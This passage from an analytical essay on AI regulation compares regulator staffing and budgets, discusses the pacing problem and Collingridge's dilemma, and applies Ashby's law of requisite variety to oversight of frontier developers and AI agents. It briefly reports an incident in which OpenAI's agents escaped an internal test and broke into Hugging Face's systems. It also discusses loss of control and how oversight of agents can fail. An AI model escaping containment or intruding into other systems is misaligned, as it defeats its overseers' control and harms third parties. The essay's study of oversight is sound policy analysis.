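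The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later, Transformer put the total at just over 125, with another 35 due by the end of 2025. That would have made about 160, but the Commission official counted 145 in summer 2026. The Commission's website has given the figure as "more than 125", which is probably out of date, and some news reports still used it in autumn 2026.

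Only about half of the 145 work in the two units closest to enforcement, AI safety (38 people by the official's count) and regulation and compliance (34). The other units do work such as promoting research in AI and robotics. If the regulation and compliance unit had handled the training-data requests alone, it would have had about one person per company.

The 38 extra posts are also less certain than some reports suggested. AP wrote in July 2026 that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, but Tech Policy Press described the posts as a proposal. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts during 2027, subject to that year's budget. These may be largely the same posts. The two units would have about 110 people if all 38 posts went to them.

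That would still be well short of what outsiders recommend, though their estimates do not all cover the same work. The think tank Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. These estimates depend on how many models the office is expected to examine and how closely, so they are more useful as a rough guide to scale than as targets.

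Funding does not match legal power. At the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025, AISI's £66 million a year is about $89 million, nearly nine times CAISI's budget. AISI started with more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, yet the AI Office can give developers orders and AISI cannot. CAISI's budget did not change in the three fiscal years to 2026, and the bill to establish CAISI in law would only double that budget. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

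The EHRC's budget is harder to compare with the others because it covers every kind of discrimination, and AI is a small part of that work. Stephenson said that keeping it at £17.1 million since 2012 amounted to a 35% cut in real terms. That sum was the minimum the commission needed for its statutory duties in 2012, and AI has since added to its work. At least 12 other British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI.

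Developers do not routinely publish how many people test their models or what the testing costs, so outsiders can't calculate a ratio of public to private testing capacity. For a sense of scale, CAISI's whole budget would cover ten pay packages of $1 million, with nothing left for computers. The October package that increased AISI's funding also included up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new state laboratory working on biological threats. That is about three times AISI's annual budget, although the companies set the price of the credits and presumably pay less than that to provide them.

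### Hiring and keeping specialists

The top salary the AI Office advertises is less than an eighth of a $1 million package. Low taxes for EU staff narrow the difference a little. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer more to people with rare skills. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

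The rules on who may apply shrink the pool of candidates further. The Commission's call is open only to EU citizens, who must also have satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language and pass an entry test. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few AI specialists are European nationals, and that those in demand tend to move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. Baneth also saw an unwritten political wish to balance nationalities as a constraint. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants for the 2027 posts had to express interest by 8 September 2026 to enter a database that the Commission consults when a post falls vacant.

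AISI avoided several of these obstacles. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it pays more than usual civil service rates. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, attributed its speed to a structure that let it operate like a start-up within government. By late 2025, AISI had about twice as many staff as the AI Office, and at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI that year. The comparison suggests that hiring rules matter a good deal, but AISI also had more money and a base in a country where many AI specialists already live.

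Fixed terms and secondments can partly solve the pay problem. A specialist who would never take a lifelong pay cut may accept one for two years, and Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty". But fixed terms also increase turnover. The Commission's new contracts last one year at first and can run for six years at most, so an office with 40 such posts would have to replace about seven people a year even if nobody left early. The initial one-year term also makes these jobs less attractive to someone with a permanent job.

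Secondments bring people in from industry for a limited period, and governments already use them widely. Canada aims to place 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in its public service. Someone who has recently worked for a developer knows where its tests are likely to be weak, which a request for documents would not reveal. But von Knebel warns that secondees, and any officials hoping for jobs in industry, may go easy on future employers.

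Some of the studies he cites find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to become good at the job. Others find that commissioners who later went into industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office. Both could be true if officials build a reputation for competence early on and start thinking about their next job towards the end. Barring officials from industry jobs for some time after they leave would limit the problem, but it would also deter some of the people the agency most wants to recruit.

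Von Knebel also warns that borrowed expertise can increase an agency's dependence if the agency retains none of it. When a specialist leaves, the agency loses the responses it could make only with his help. It keeps some of them if it has his test programs, his notes on how to interpret the results and a colleague he has trained.

### Why headcount is not variety

V(R) is the number of different responses a regulator can make, so hiring more staff doesn't necessarily raise it. Ashby's farmer could tell chicks apart only by breed, and his wife's help let him sort them into more classes because she could tell their sex. A second farmer who knew only breeds would have doubled the sorting speed without adding any classes. A new tester at the AI Office can likewise bring a skill that nobody there has, or help the office do more of what it already does.

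An agency's variety also depends on how it organises its decisions. Suppose 38 officials each handle a separate case and decide independently whether to open an investigation. Together they can produce 38 bits of variety. If all 38 work on a single case and make one such decision, they produce 1 bit, though the decision may be much better.

Headcount does affect speed. Ashby's general would have received twice as much intelligence with twenty signallers, and an agency with too few people to read its reports is limited in the same way, whatever its range of skills. More staff will usually help such an agency, but the number hired is a poor guide to how much.

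The skills of the new staff can matter more than their number. The Commission's call lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in model security, social research and computing hardware. The Commission also asks for people who understand particular risks, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Forty hires spread across these fields would add more variety than forty who all test for cyber risks. When Virkkunen gave her count, most of the AI safety unit's staff already had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control.

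Safety institutes have also found flaws that much larger developers missed, which suggests that a good team with early access can learn important things about a model without matching the developer's staff. In April 2026 AISI evaluated Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said afterwards that many other countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work.

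Measuring an agency's work would be more informative than counting its staff. The agency could report how many frontier models it tested in a year, what share of all releases that was, and how many of its findings were new to the developer. A finding the developer already had may be useful as confirmation, but it adds little to the range of hazards that the agency and the developer can detect between them.

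Delay is another useful measure, especially if the agency records each stage separately. A long wait before testers get access to a model points to a lack of information or legal power. A long interval between access and a finding suggests too few people, poor tools or too little computing time. If months then pass before the developer changes anything, the weak point is probably the agency's effectors, its means of acting on developers. The EU's difficulty with Mythos seems to have been mainly about access, so another 38 staff would have done little to shorten the delay.

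Agencies could game these measures too, as English health organisations did with their targets. The easiest way to test more models is to test each one superficially. The proportion of planted flaws that testers find would be harder to game. A developer or an outside laboratory could build known flaws into a model, hand it over without disclosing them, and check how many the agency found. That would measure fairly directly how many kinds of disturbance the agency's detectors can distinguish, but only among the kinds that somebody has thought to plant.

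## The gap in speed: the pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and the bodies that oversee it. Staff and budget figures don't show this difference in speed, because they compare regulators with developers at a single moment. The standard source is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of essays that mostly predates concern about large AI models.

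Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that the gap is widening from both sides. Computing power, DNA sequencing and brain scanning have improved exponentially for decades, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under hardly any.

One of Marchant's examples involves no new technology. The US Congress tied the duties of areas with ozone pollution to an ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically. After a revision, it would be absurd to enforce the old duties unaltered. So part of the pacing problem comes from writing laws as if knowledge won't change, which can cause trouble even when change is slow.

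### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

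The pacing problem is a matter of relative speed, so a fast enough regulator would not have it. A regulator that could write a rule overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because in a technology's early years it would not know what to write. The dilemma can also arise with a slow technology. Cities were rebuilt around the car over decades, and quick rule-making would not make that easy to undo.

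Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list them, and they include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits the last remedy poorly, since a few companies train the largest models in enormous data centres.

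The dilemma also rests on assumptions that may not hold. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge is only partly true of AI, because testers can find some hazards before a model is released, as AISI did with Mythos. But tests may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a model or when companies build it into other systems.

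Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the dilemma from a developer's side in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not say what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better rules later. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear and worried that government action was at least a year behind. Anthropic had an interest in light early rules, so his account isn't neutral, but the uncertainty he describes was real.

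Intervention can lose its effect while regulators wait for evidence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic. Closing borders is most useful before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. They suggest that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time even as the evidence improves.

### Where the time goes

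A regulator's delay has several stages, and extra staff would help with only some of them. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models show how long each stage can take.

| Stage | What happened in the EU | Would more staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a hazard | The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for general-purpose models. | Yes, if they have the right skills and access |
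| Agreeing a rule | Legislators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. | Very little |
| Acquiring powers | Duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the power to enforce them from August 2026. | No, because the Act set the dates |
| Deciding a case | The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. | Yes, apart from the time companies need to reply and appeal |

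Better expertise might have helped the Commission notice general-purpose models sooner. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples, appeared in 2020, a year before the proposal. But a regulator's staff need computing power as well as skill to notice such developments. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold the companies to account. A regulator may also hear of an incident inside a company late, or not at all.

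Agreeing on a rule takes time mainly because people disagree. An agency can't win a majority for a rule just by drafting it well. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) reports that the treatment of the most capable models was hotly contested in the final weeks of negotiations, and that industry lobbied to keep the models that many AI products are built on out of the AI Act. In the United States, Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* reports little urgency among lawmakers, despite calls for oversight from the industry itself.

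Just over five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers. The first requests then took 27 days. Doubling the AI Office's staff would have done little to shorten most of those five years, but it could greatly shorten each case from now on.

Most of Marchant's remedies change procedures rather than add staff. Expedited rule-making would shorten the wait for a rule, and specialised courts could decide cases faster. Sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and compulsory reviews would make someone notice when a rule is out of date. The EU uses another procedure, the delegated act, which lets the Commission change parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Verfassungsblog concedes that this sacrifices some democratic legitimacy, although Parliament and the member states' governments can object.

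Voluntary agreements avoid the wait for legal powers. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. At a meeting in December, they agreed to have an external auditor in place by the end of that month and minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That would be much faster than the EU managed, but nobody can force a company to meet these deadlines.

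### Three doublings in a year

The year between the EU's duties taking effect and its power to enforce them allows a rough estimate of the gap in speed. Researchers measure AI progress partly by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. In 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for this length at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four.

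If L is the regulator's delay and T is the doubling time, the length of task that models can manage grows during the delay by a factor of 2 to the power L/T. A delay of 12 months and a doubling time of 4 months give three doublings, or a factor of eight. If models could manage two-hour tasks when the duties began, their successors could manage sixteen-hour tasks, about two working days, when enforcement began. The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, and would be sixteen at three months and four at six months.

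The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- Task length is not a measure of danger. The tests consist largely of software and similar technical work, and nobody has shown that a model that can work eight times as long presents eight times as many kinds of hazard.
- The longest tasks are hard to measure. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.
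- Companies already had legal duties during the year, and they knew that enforcement was coming. Many will have prepared for it.
- Regulators can use AI too. Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary, despite its faults, because people can't check systems at the scale on which companies deploy them.
- The wait for powers happens once. Now that the Commission has them, the delay that matters is the time it takes to decide a case, unless a new hazard falls outside the existing duties.

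The Act's wider history only partly supports the pacing problem. The claim fits the 2021 proposal well. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for a kind of system the proposal did not mention. Lawfare has criticised many American bills for the same weakness, because they define AI as if it were a static technology.

The 2026 amendments are weaker evidence. They postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as assessing whether someone will reoffend, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For the earlier group the postponement was 16 months, or four doublings of the length of task that the best model can complete. But that length has little bearing on whether a police force should use a simple risk score, and legislators chose the postponement partly because the technical standards for companies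 to follow were late. The EU was slow to finish its own rules, which would have been a problem even if AI had stopped improving.

### When a late response stops counting

Under Ashby's rules, a regulator must complete its move before the outcome forms. A response that arrives after the next disturbance does not count as a response to the previous one.

A regulator that responds late can do as badly as one that chooses its responses at random. If each disturbance is independent of the last and the regulator always uses the response that suited the previous one, its response has no connection with the current disturbance, so having several responses helps it no more than having one.

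This result depends on each disturbance being unrelated to the one before. If hazards change every twelve months and the regulator takes four months to respond, its response fits for the remaining eight. If hazards change every four months and the regulator takes twelve to respond, its response fits only by chance. If hazards don't change, the regulator's delay matters only once.

The speed at which the kinds of hazard change therefore matters more than the speed at which capabilities grow, and much less is known about it. Some responses probably carry over from one model to the next. For example, a safeguard against requests for help with a biological weapon addresses the same danger in both models, although it may need to be stronger in the newer one. A test designed for a chatbot that answers questions would carry over less well to a system that can act independently on the internet.

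### How far the gap can be narrowed

General duties stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks can apply to models that nobody has imagined, while a legally required test may be obsolete within a year. Marchant recommends principles-based regulation for this reason, and *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter 2011) is devoted to the idea. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that rules meant to anticipate every contingency have inherent limits.

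General wording, however, shifts some of the work from the legislature to the agency. The legislature agrees on a rule sooner, but the agency needs more time and expertise to decide what "serious" means for each model, and a company may dispute its decision. This is often a good trade, since more staff can speed up the agency's decisions but can do little about a deadlocked parliament. It would be a poor trade for an agency with few specialists.

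General terms can also rest on assumptions that become outdated. The AI Act defines systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", but Kolt and colleagues object that the worst effects of complex systems may not be foreseeable before they happen. Making rules easy to change does not fully solve the problem, because it can also make them easy to revoke. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023 without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

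Some delay improves rules. If the EU had adopted the 2021 proposal at once, its law would have had no category for the models that now cause most concern. Amodei accepts that governments are often right to be slow, because they have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But in his introduction to the 2011 book, Andrew Askland points out that if officials wait until a technology is nearly ready, it can become "locked in" to the systems around it. Officials who follow it from early on may be able to influence its design while it is still easy to change.

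Governments can also act quickly when they choose to. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and Fortune (2026) reports that officials' findings about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay that model's full release. Neither step required a new law. This suggests that a legislature concerned about speed should set out the government's powers in advance and leave only individual cases to be decided later.

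### Proposals to slow the frontier

Verfassungsblog observes that the two ways to deal with a pacing problem are to speed up oversight and to slow down the technology. The growth factor during a delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time, so doubling the doubling time has the same effect as halving the delay. If progress had been half as fast, the EU's year without enforcement would have included one and a half doublings, a factor of 2.8 instead of 8. A six-month delay at the actual speed would have given the same figure. Slower progress would also give parliaments more time for the stages that extra staff can't shorten.

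In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, since none yet existed, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

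In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. By pacing he meant taking enough time to make models safe, without halting training. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. At a doubling time of four months, that period would span three to six doublings.

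Anthropic has since slowed down slightly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the first stage of training the company's next flagship model. Six weeks is about a third of the doubling time for the length of task that models can complete, so the delay would reduce that length by a factor of about 1.3. The real effect is probably smaller, since Anthropic continued some smaller-scale research.

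A slowdown lowers the variety of disturbances only if it slows development itself. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent misuse by customers, but not accidents inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of the models involved had not been released.

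Competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI's leading figures that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk starting it. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wanted antitrust waivers, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

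Critics also distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. Karpf expects the company to revise its commitments when they get in its way, and he thinks outside supervision works only if the government compels it. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by calling for a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model, but the worry remains that Anthropic would shape such a law around its own practices.

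The US government has so far rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered Amodei's call by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold China back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that China would overtake a slower United States. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they would be hard to test without trying the policy.

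The value of a pause also depends on what governments would do with the time. At a panel in September 2026, Lee Tiedrich, a former adviser at the US Commerce Department, said that pauses don't work. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, replied that the companies were asking for "a pause for governance" and not a pause in technology. A pause for governance requires legislators to use the time to agree rules and grant powers. The EU has already done much of that for general-purpose models, so extra months would give the AI Office time to examine them. Britain and the US federal government still lack such powers, so extra months would help them much less unless legislators acted in that time.

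## The argument that regulators must match developers, premise by premise

Frontier developers pay better than regulators, know more about their own models and act faster. That alone does not prove that regulation will fail, because a small inspectorate can keep a large industry safe if the industry goes wrong in few and familiar ways. The law of requisite variety seems to supply the missing step. The argument runs:

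1. The regulator and the developer stand in the same relation as R and D in Ashby's game. The developer's work creates disturbances, and the regulator has to respond to them.
2. Developers and their models can produce more distinct problems than the regulator has responses.
3. Only some outcomes are acceptable.
4. Therefore unacceptable outcomes will occur unless the regulator gains variety or the developer loses it.

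The conclusion also depends on no outcome appearing twice in a column, a condition that is easy to leave out because it sounds like a technicality.

### Who argues this way

The boldest version of the argument concerns companies in general. *A sustainable future for corporate governance theory and practice* (Turnbull, 2017) calls it "impossible" for government regulators to control complex firms reliably from the top down. It starts from the channel version of the law, under which reorganising a regulator cannot overcome the limit on how much information it can carry. It also cites estimates from Peter Cochrane, a former head of British Telecom's research laboratories, that people can take in data, mostly by eye, about 10,000 times faster than they can pass it on.

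Turnbull proposes supplementing the regulator, which Ashby's law permits. Employees, customers, suppliers and local communities would have their own councils, with their own information and some power over the firm. He points to the John Lewis Partnership, Visa International and the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, which he describes as successful organisations with over a hundred boards. In UNSW's *The Oxford Project*, a short comment on how to measure regulators' performance, he adds that even auditors and rating agencies together would not be enough, because "matching complexity is required".

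Turnbull's evidence is much too weak to support the word "impossible". The figures describe eyes and voices, and he does not compare them with any count of the ways a firm can go wrong. The successful organisations suggest that his design can work, but they do not suggest that regulators of ordinary firms must fail. His remedy also only partly suits frontier AI. Customers notice a bad product, and employees may notice a careless test. But if a stranger makes a pathogen with a model's help, the people at risk know nothing about the model.

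Other writers apply the law to AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out sequences of actions with little supervision. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a single audit is "in the wrong class" as the only means of overseeing such agents, because it acts once and the agents keep producing new behaviour. He calls this argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof" and grades it C in a register of his claims, meaning the inference is defensible but contestable.

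The word "only" matters in Janssen's claim. A yearly inspection of a fire door can be enough because the door stays in place the rest of the year. Likewise, a yearly audit of agents might be enough if it checks controls that work all year, but it fails if nothing else responds to the agents between audits.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) are less cautious in *The CASE Framework*. They argue that human oversight without technical aids "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially and human capacity does not. For oversight to work, they say, human variety multiplied by the gain from tools such as automated triage must at least equal the agents' peak variety.

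One formula offered in support does not show this. If A is the agents' behaviour and S is the overseers' state, the formula is H(S) ≥ H(A) − H(A|S). The right-hand side is the information that S carries about A, which can never exceed the entropy of S. Every overseer therefore satisfies the formula, including one whose state never changes, for whom both sides are zero.

The condition with the multiplier is a real constraint, but it assumes that each kind of behaviour needs its own response. Telukunta and colleagues do not rely on that assumption in their own recommendations. They advise companies to divide agents into isolated groups, so that an error cannot spread beyond its group whatever happens inside it, and to cap what an agent can spend. Either measure works against a wide range of mishaps without anyone having to tell them apart.

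Both papers concern organisations that oversee agents of their own. Any limit on what such an organisation can see will tend to limit what a public regulator can see too, since the regulator relies largely on the organisation's reports.

### The developer reacts

D in Ashby's game has nothing to lose. A developer does, and it knows something about how the regulator will respond. In the original table of eight disturbances and four responses, suppose that only outcome a is acceptable. The regulator can then deal with disturbances 1 to 4 and has no good answer to 5 to 8. How well it does depends on the other player:

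- If the disturbances arise at random, it gets a half the time.
- If the developer profits from escaping control, it will choose 5 to 8, and the regulator never gets a.
- If the developer must pay for the harm that follows from 5 to 8, and the payment exceeds the profit, it will avoid them, and the regulator always gets a.

The regulator has the same four responses each time, so liability and fines can do what would otherwise take four more responses, without anybody using them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety, and applies the law of requisite variety to the latter. A power adds to an agency's effective variety only if the agency would use it, but such a power can deter a developer so well that the agency never has to.

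Deterring AI developers works only if somebody is likely to trace the harm to them, and it works less well when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. It also does little about events that the developer neither wants nor foresees. OpenAI did not choose to have its agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no such decision for a larger fine to reverse, although the fine might have made the company more careful about containing them.

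A developer also controls its own models, so it is not simply the regulator's opponent. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They think this takes requisite variety, but also the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and parts whose goals agree well enough with those of the whole. The last condition matters here because a developer's safety team adds to the variety available for control if it wants what the state wants, but adds to the variety the regulator faces if its job is to get models past the regulator.

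The regulator does not act alone either. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, notes that the law works best where one controller has sole charge of one target, which is rare in social life. The kidneys and the liver regulate the blood together without sharing information. Parents and teachers both regulate a child, sometimes to different ends. Courts, insurers, customers and several governments all act on the same few AI developers, so the staff of any one agency is a poor measure of R. But their efforts can conflict, so adding up their powers would overstate their combined control.

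Ashby's game therefore describes accidents better than decisions. When a model behaves in a way nobody intended, penalties do not deter the source of the disturbance, so the regulator must either have a suitable response or rely on the developer to have one.

### The number of problems depends on the observer

Frontier models probably have more ways to go wrong than a public body has ways to respond, because they are general-purpose and the possibilities multiply when they interact. Ten agents that can affect one another form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. The size of the gap depends on how finely one divides up the problems, and nobody appears to have measured it for a real regulator.

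Berrisford describes a thermostat whose scale runs from 0 to 100 degrees Celsius. Marking the scale in Fahrenheit would give it more divisions, but the thermostat distinguishes only two states, too cold and warm enough, because it can only turn the heater on or off. For a large business with thousands of variables, Berrisford considers the total number of states "incalculable".

For example, an incident form with 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million kinds of incident, or 20 bits. An agency with five possible responses has 2.3 bits, so it seems to be nearly 18 bits short. But if officials sort the incidents by which of the five responses suits each one, there are only five kinds of incident, and the shortage disappears. The agency's own variety also depends on how it is counted. An agency that can set a fine at any whole number of euros up to 15 million has nearly 24 bits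 of responses on paper, but a large developer would hardly notice the difference between most of those fines.

Large counts alone are therefore weak evidence. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (2019) disputes a similar inference in cybernetics, that even modest ways of gaining knowledge would exceed the planet's computing capacity.

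Some writers have tried to measure variety. Lowe and Tinker (1976), in *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, turned a model based on the law into things an investigator could observe, with instruments for measuring them, but they were concerned with control inside enterprises. An exercise in Ashby's book instead infers the variety of disturbances from successful control. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, or about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship must normally amount to no more than that. The estimate is too low if the hull absorbs some of the disturbances.

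This method might give a rough figure for a mature industry, but it can't yet give one for frontier AI, which has no long record of successful regulation to work back from.

For policy, the smallest number of responses that leaves an acceptable outcome for every problem is a better measure than the number of possible problems. A regulator needs two responses for two problems only if no single response is good enough for both. The number of responses needed therefore depends on what the regulator can do and what the public will accept, as well as on the developer.

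### Few responses can be enough

The number of responses a regulator needs depends on how many outcomes are acceptable. If the original table's pattern continues to eight columns, a regulator that accepts only outcome a needs all eight responses. One that accepts every outcome except h needs two, because response α gives an acceptable outcome against disturbances 1 to 7 and β gives one against 8.

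Under the law, a regulator thus needs the most variety when it wants one exact result and the least when it wants only to avoid a few disasters. An agency responsible for catastrophic risks from AI is closer to the second case, since it can ignore a model's bad poetry or wrong directions. But it must recognise disturbance 8 when it occurs, and a single mistake could do great harm.

In the table below, the regulator again has four responses, but the power to halt a release replaces the last one, δ. Outcome s means the model stays unreleased, with no harm and no benefit. Both a and s are acceptable.

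| Disturbance | α | β | γ | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | h | g | s |
| 2 | b | **a** | h | s |
| 3 | c | b | **a** | s |
| 4 | d | c | b | **s** |
| 5 | e | d | c | **s** |
| 6 | f | e | d | **s** |
| 7 | g | f | e | **s** |
| 8 | h | g | f | **s** |

The regulator now gets an acceptable outcome every time, and would do so even if it could only halt. The law no longer applies because it requires that no outcome repeat within a column, and s appears eight times in one. In Ashby's adjusted formula, with k set to 8 for the outcome that recurs most often, the floor is 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 bits. Variety cannot be negative, so the formula imposes no limit.

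Statements of the law that leave out the condition therefore claim too much. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as a foundation for designing AI agents, describes a regulator with fewer states than its environment as one that "cannot neutralize all disturbances". But the regulator that can only halt releases neutralises eight disturbances with one response. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, states the assumption more explicitly, saying that if a regulator reacted in the same way to two different disturbances, two different results would follow. Halting a release is meant to produce the same result for different disturbances, so the assumption does not hold there.

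Halting a release forgoes its benefit. Suppose that outcome a is worth 10 to the public, s is worth nothing, and the eight disturbances are equally likely. A regulator that always halts produces no benefit. The regulator in the table, which halts in five cases out of eight, produces an average benefit of 3.75. One with eight well-chosen responses, as in the extended original table, produces 10. Extra variety is still valuable because it gives the public more benefit at the same level of safety. Officials who believe that releases are worth little will want less variety than officials who expect a great deal from AI.

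Halting is also less reliable than it appears in the table. If disturbance 8 is an agent that escapes during an internal test, stopping the release comes too late, and the bottom right-hand cell should contain something much worse than s. No response in that row is then acceptable, so the regulator fails whether it has one response or four. A new response would help only if it worked against that disturbance. Halting also comes too late when copies of a model's weights are already circulating.

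An agency may also hesitate to halt anything, because the developer will complain at once and the public may never learn what harm the halt prevented. Governments do not always hesitate, as the American interventions against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 showed. But a response that officials are reluctant to use contributes less than its column in the table implies.

The final step of the argument also leaves out remedies that change neither the regulator nor the developer. The Principia Cybernetica entry includes a term for buffering, the variety a system absorbs without responding, as the tortoise's shell does. If companies patch their software quickly, many different AI-assisted attacks have the same harmless outcome, although the regulator has gained no variety and the developer has lost none. A society may also decide to tolerate an outcome it used to reject, which formally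 reduces the variety required but may be a bad idea.

### Is the law a tautology?

A more basic objection is that the law has no empirical content. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law. He argues that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may lead designers of controllers to miss options. He still accepts it as one possible strategy, which may suit particular situations.

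Ashby had conceded part of this thirty-five years earlier. He presented the law as a theorem that no experiment could refute and called it "trite in the simple cases". In his simple case, a press photographer has twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting, and the camera obviously needs at least twenty settings if all the negatives are to come out alike. He thought the law was useful in large systems, where intuition fails. Berrisford also treats it as a mathematical truth and not a physical law.

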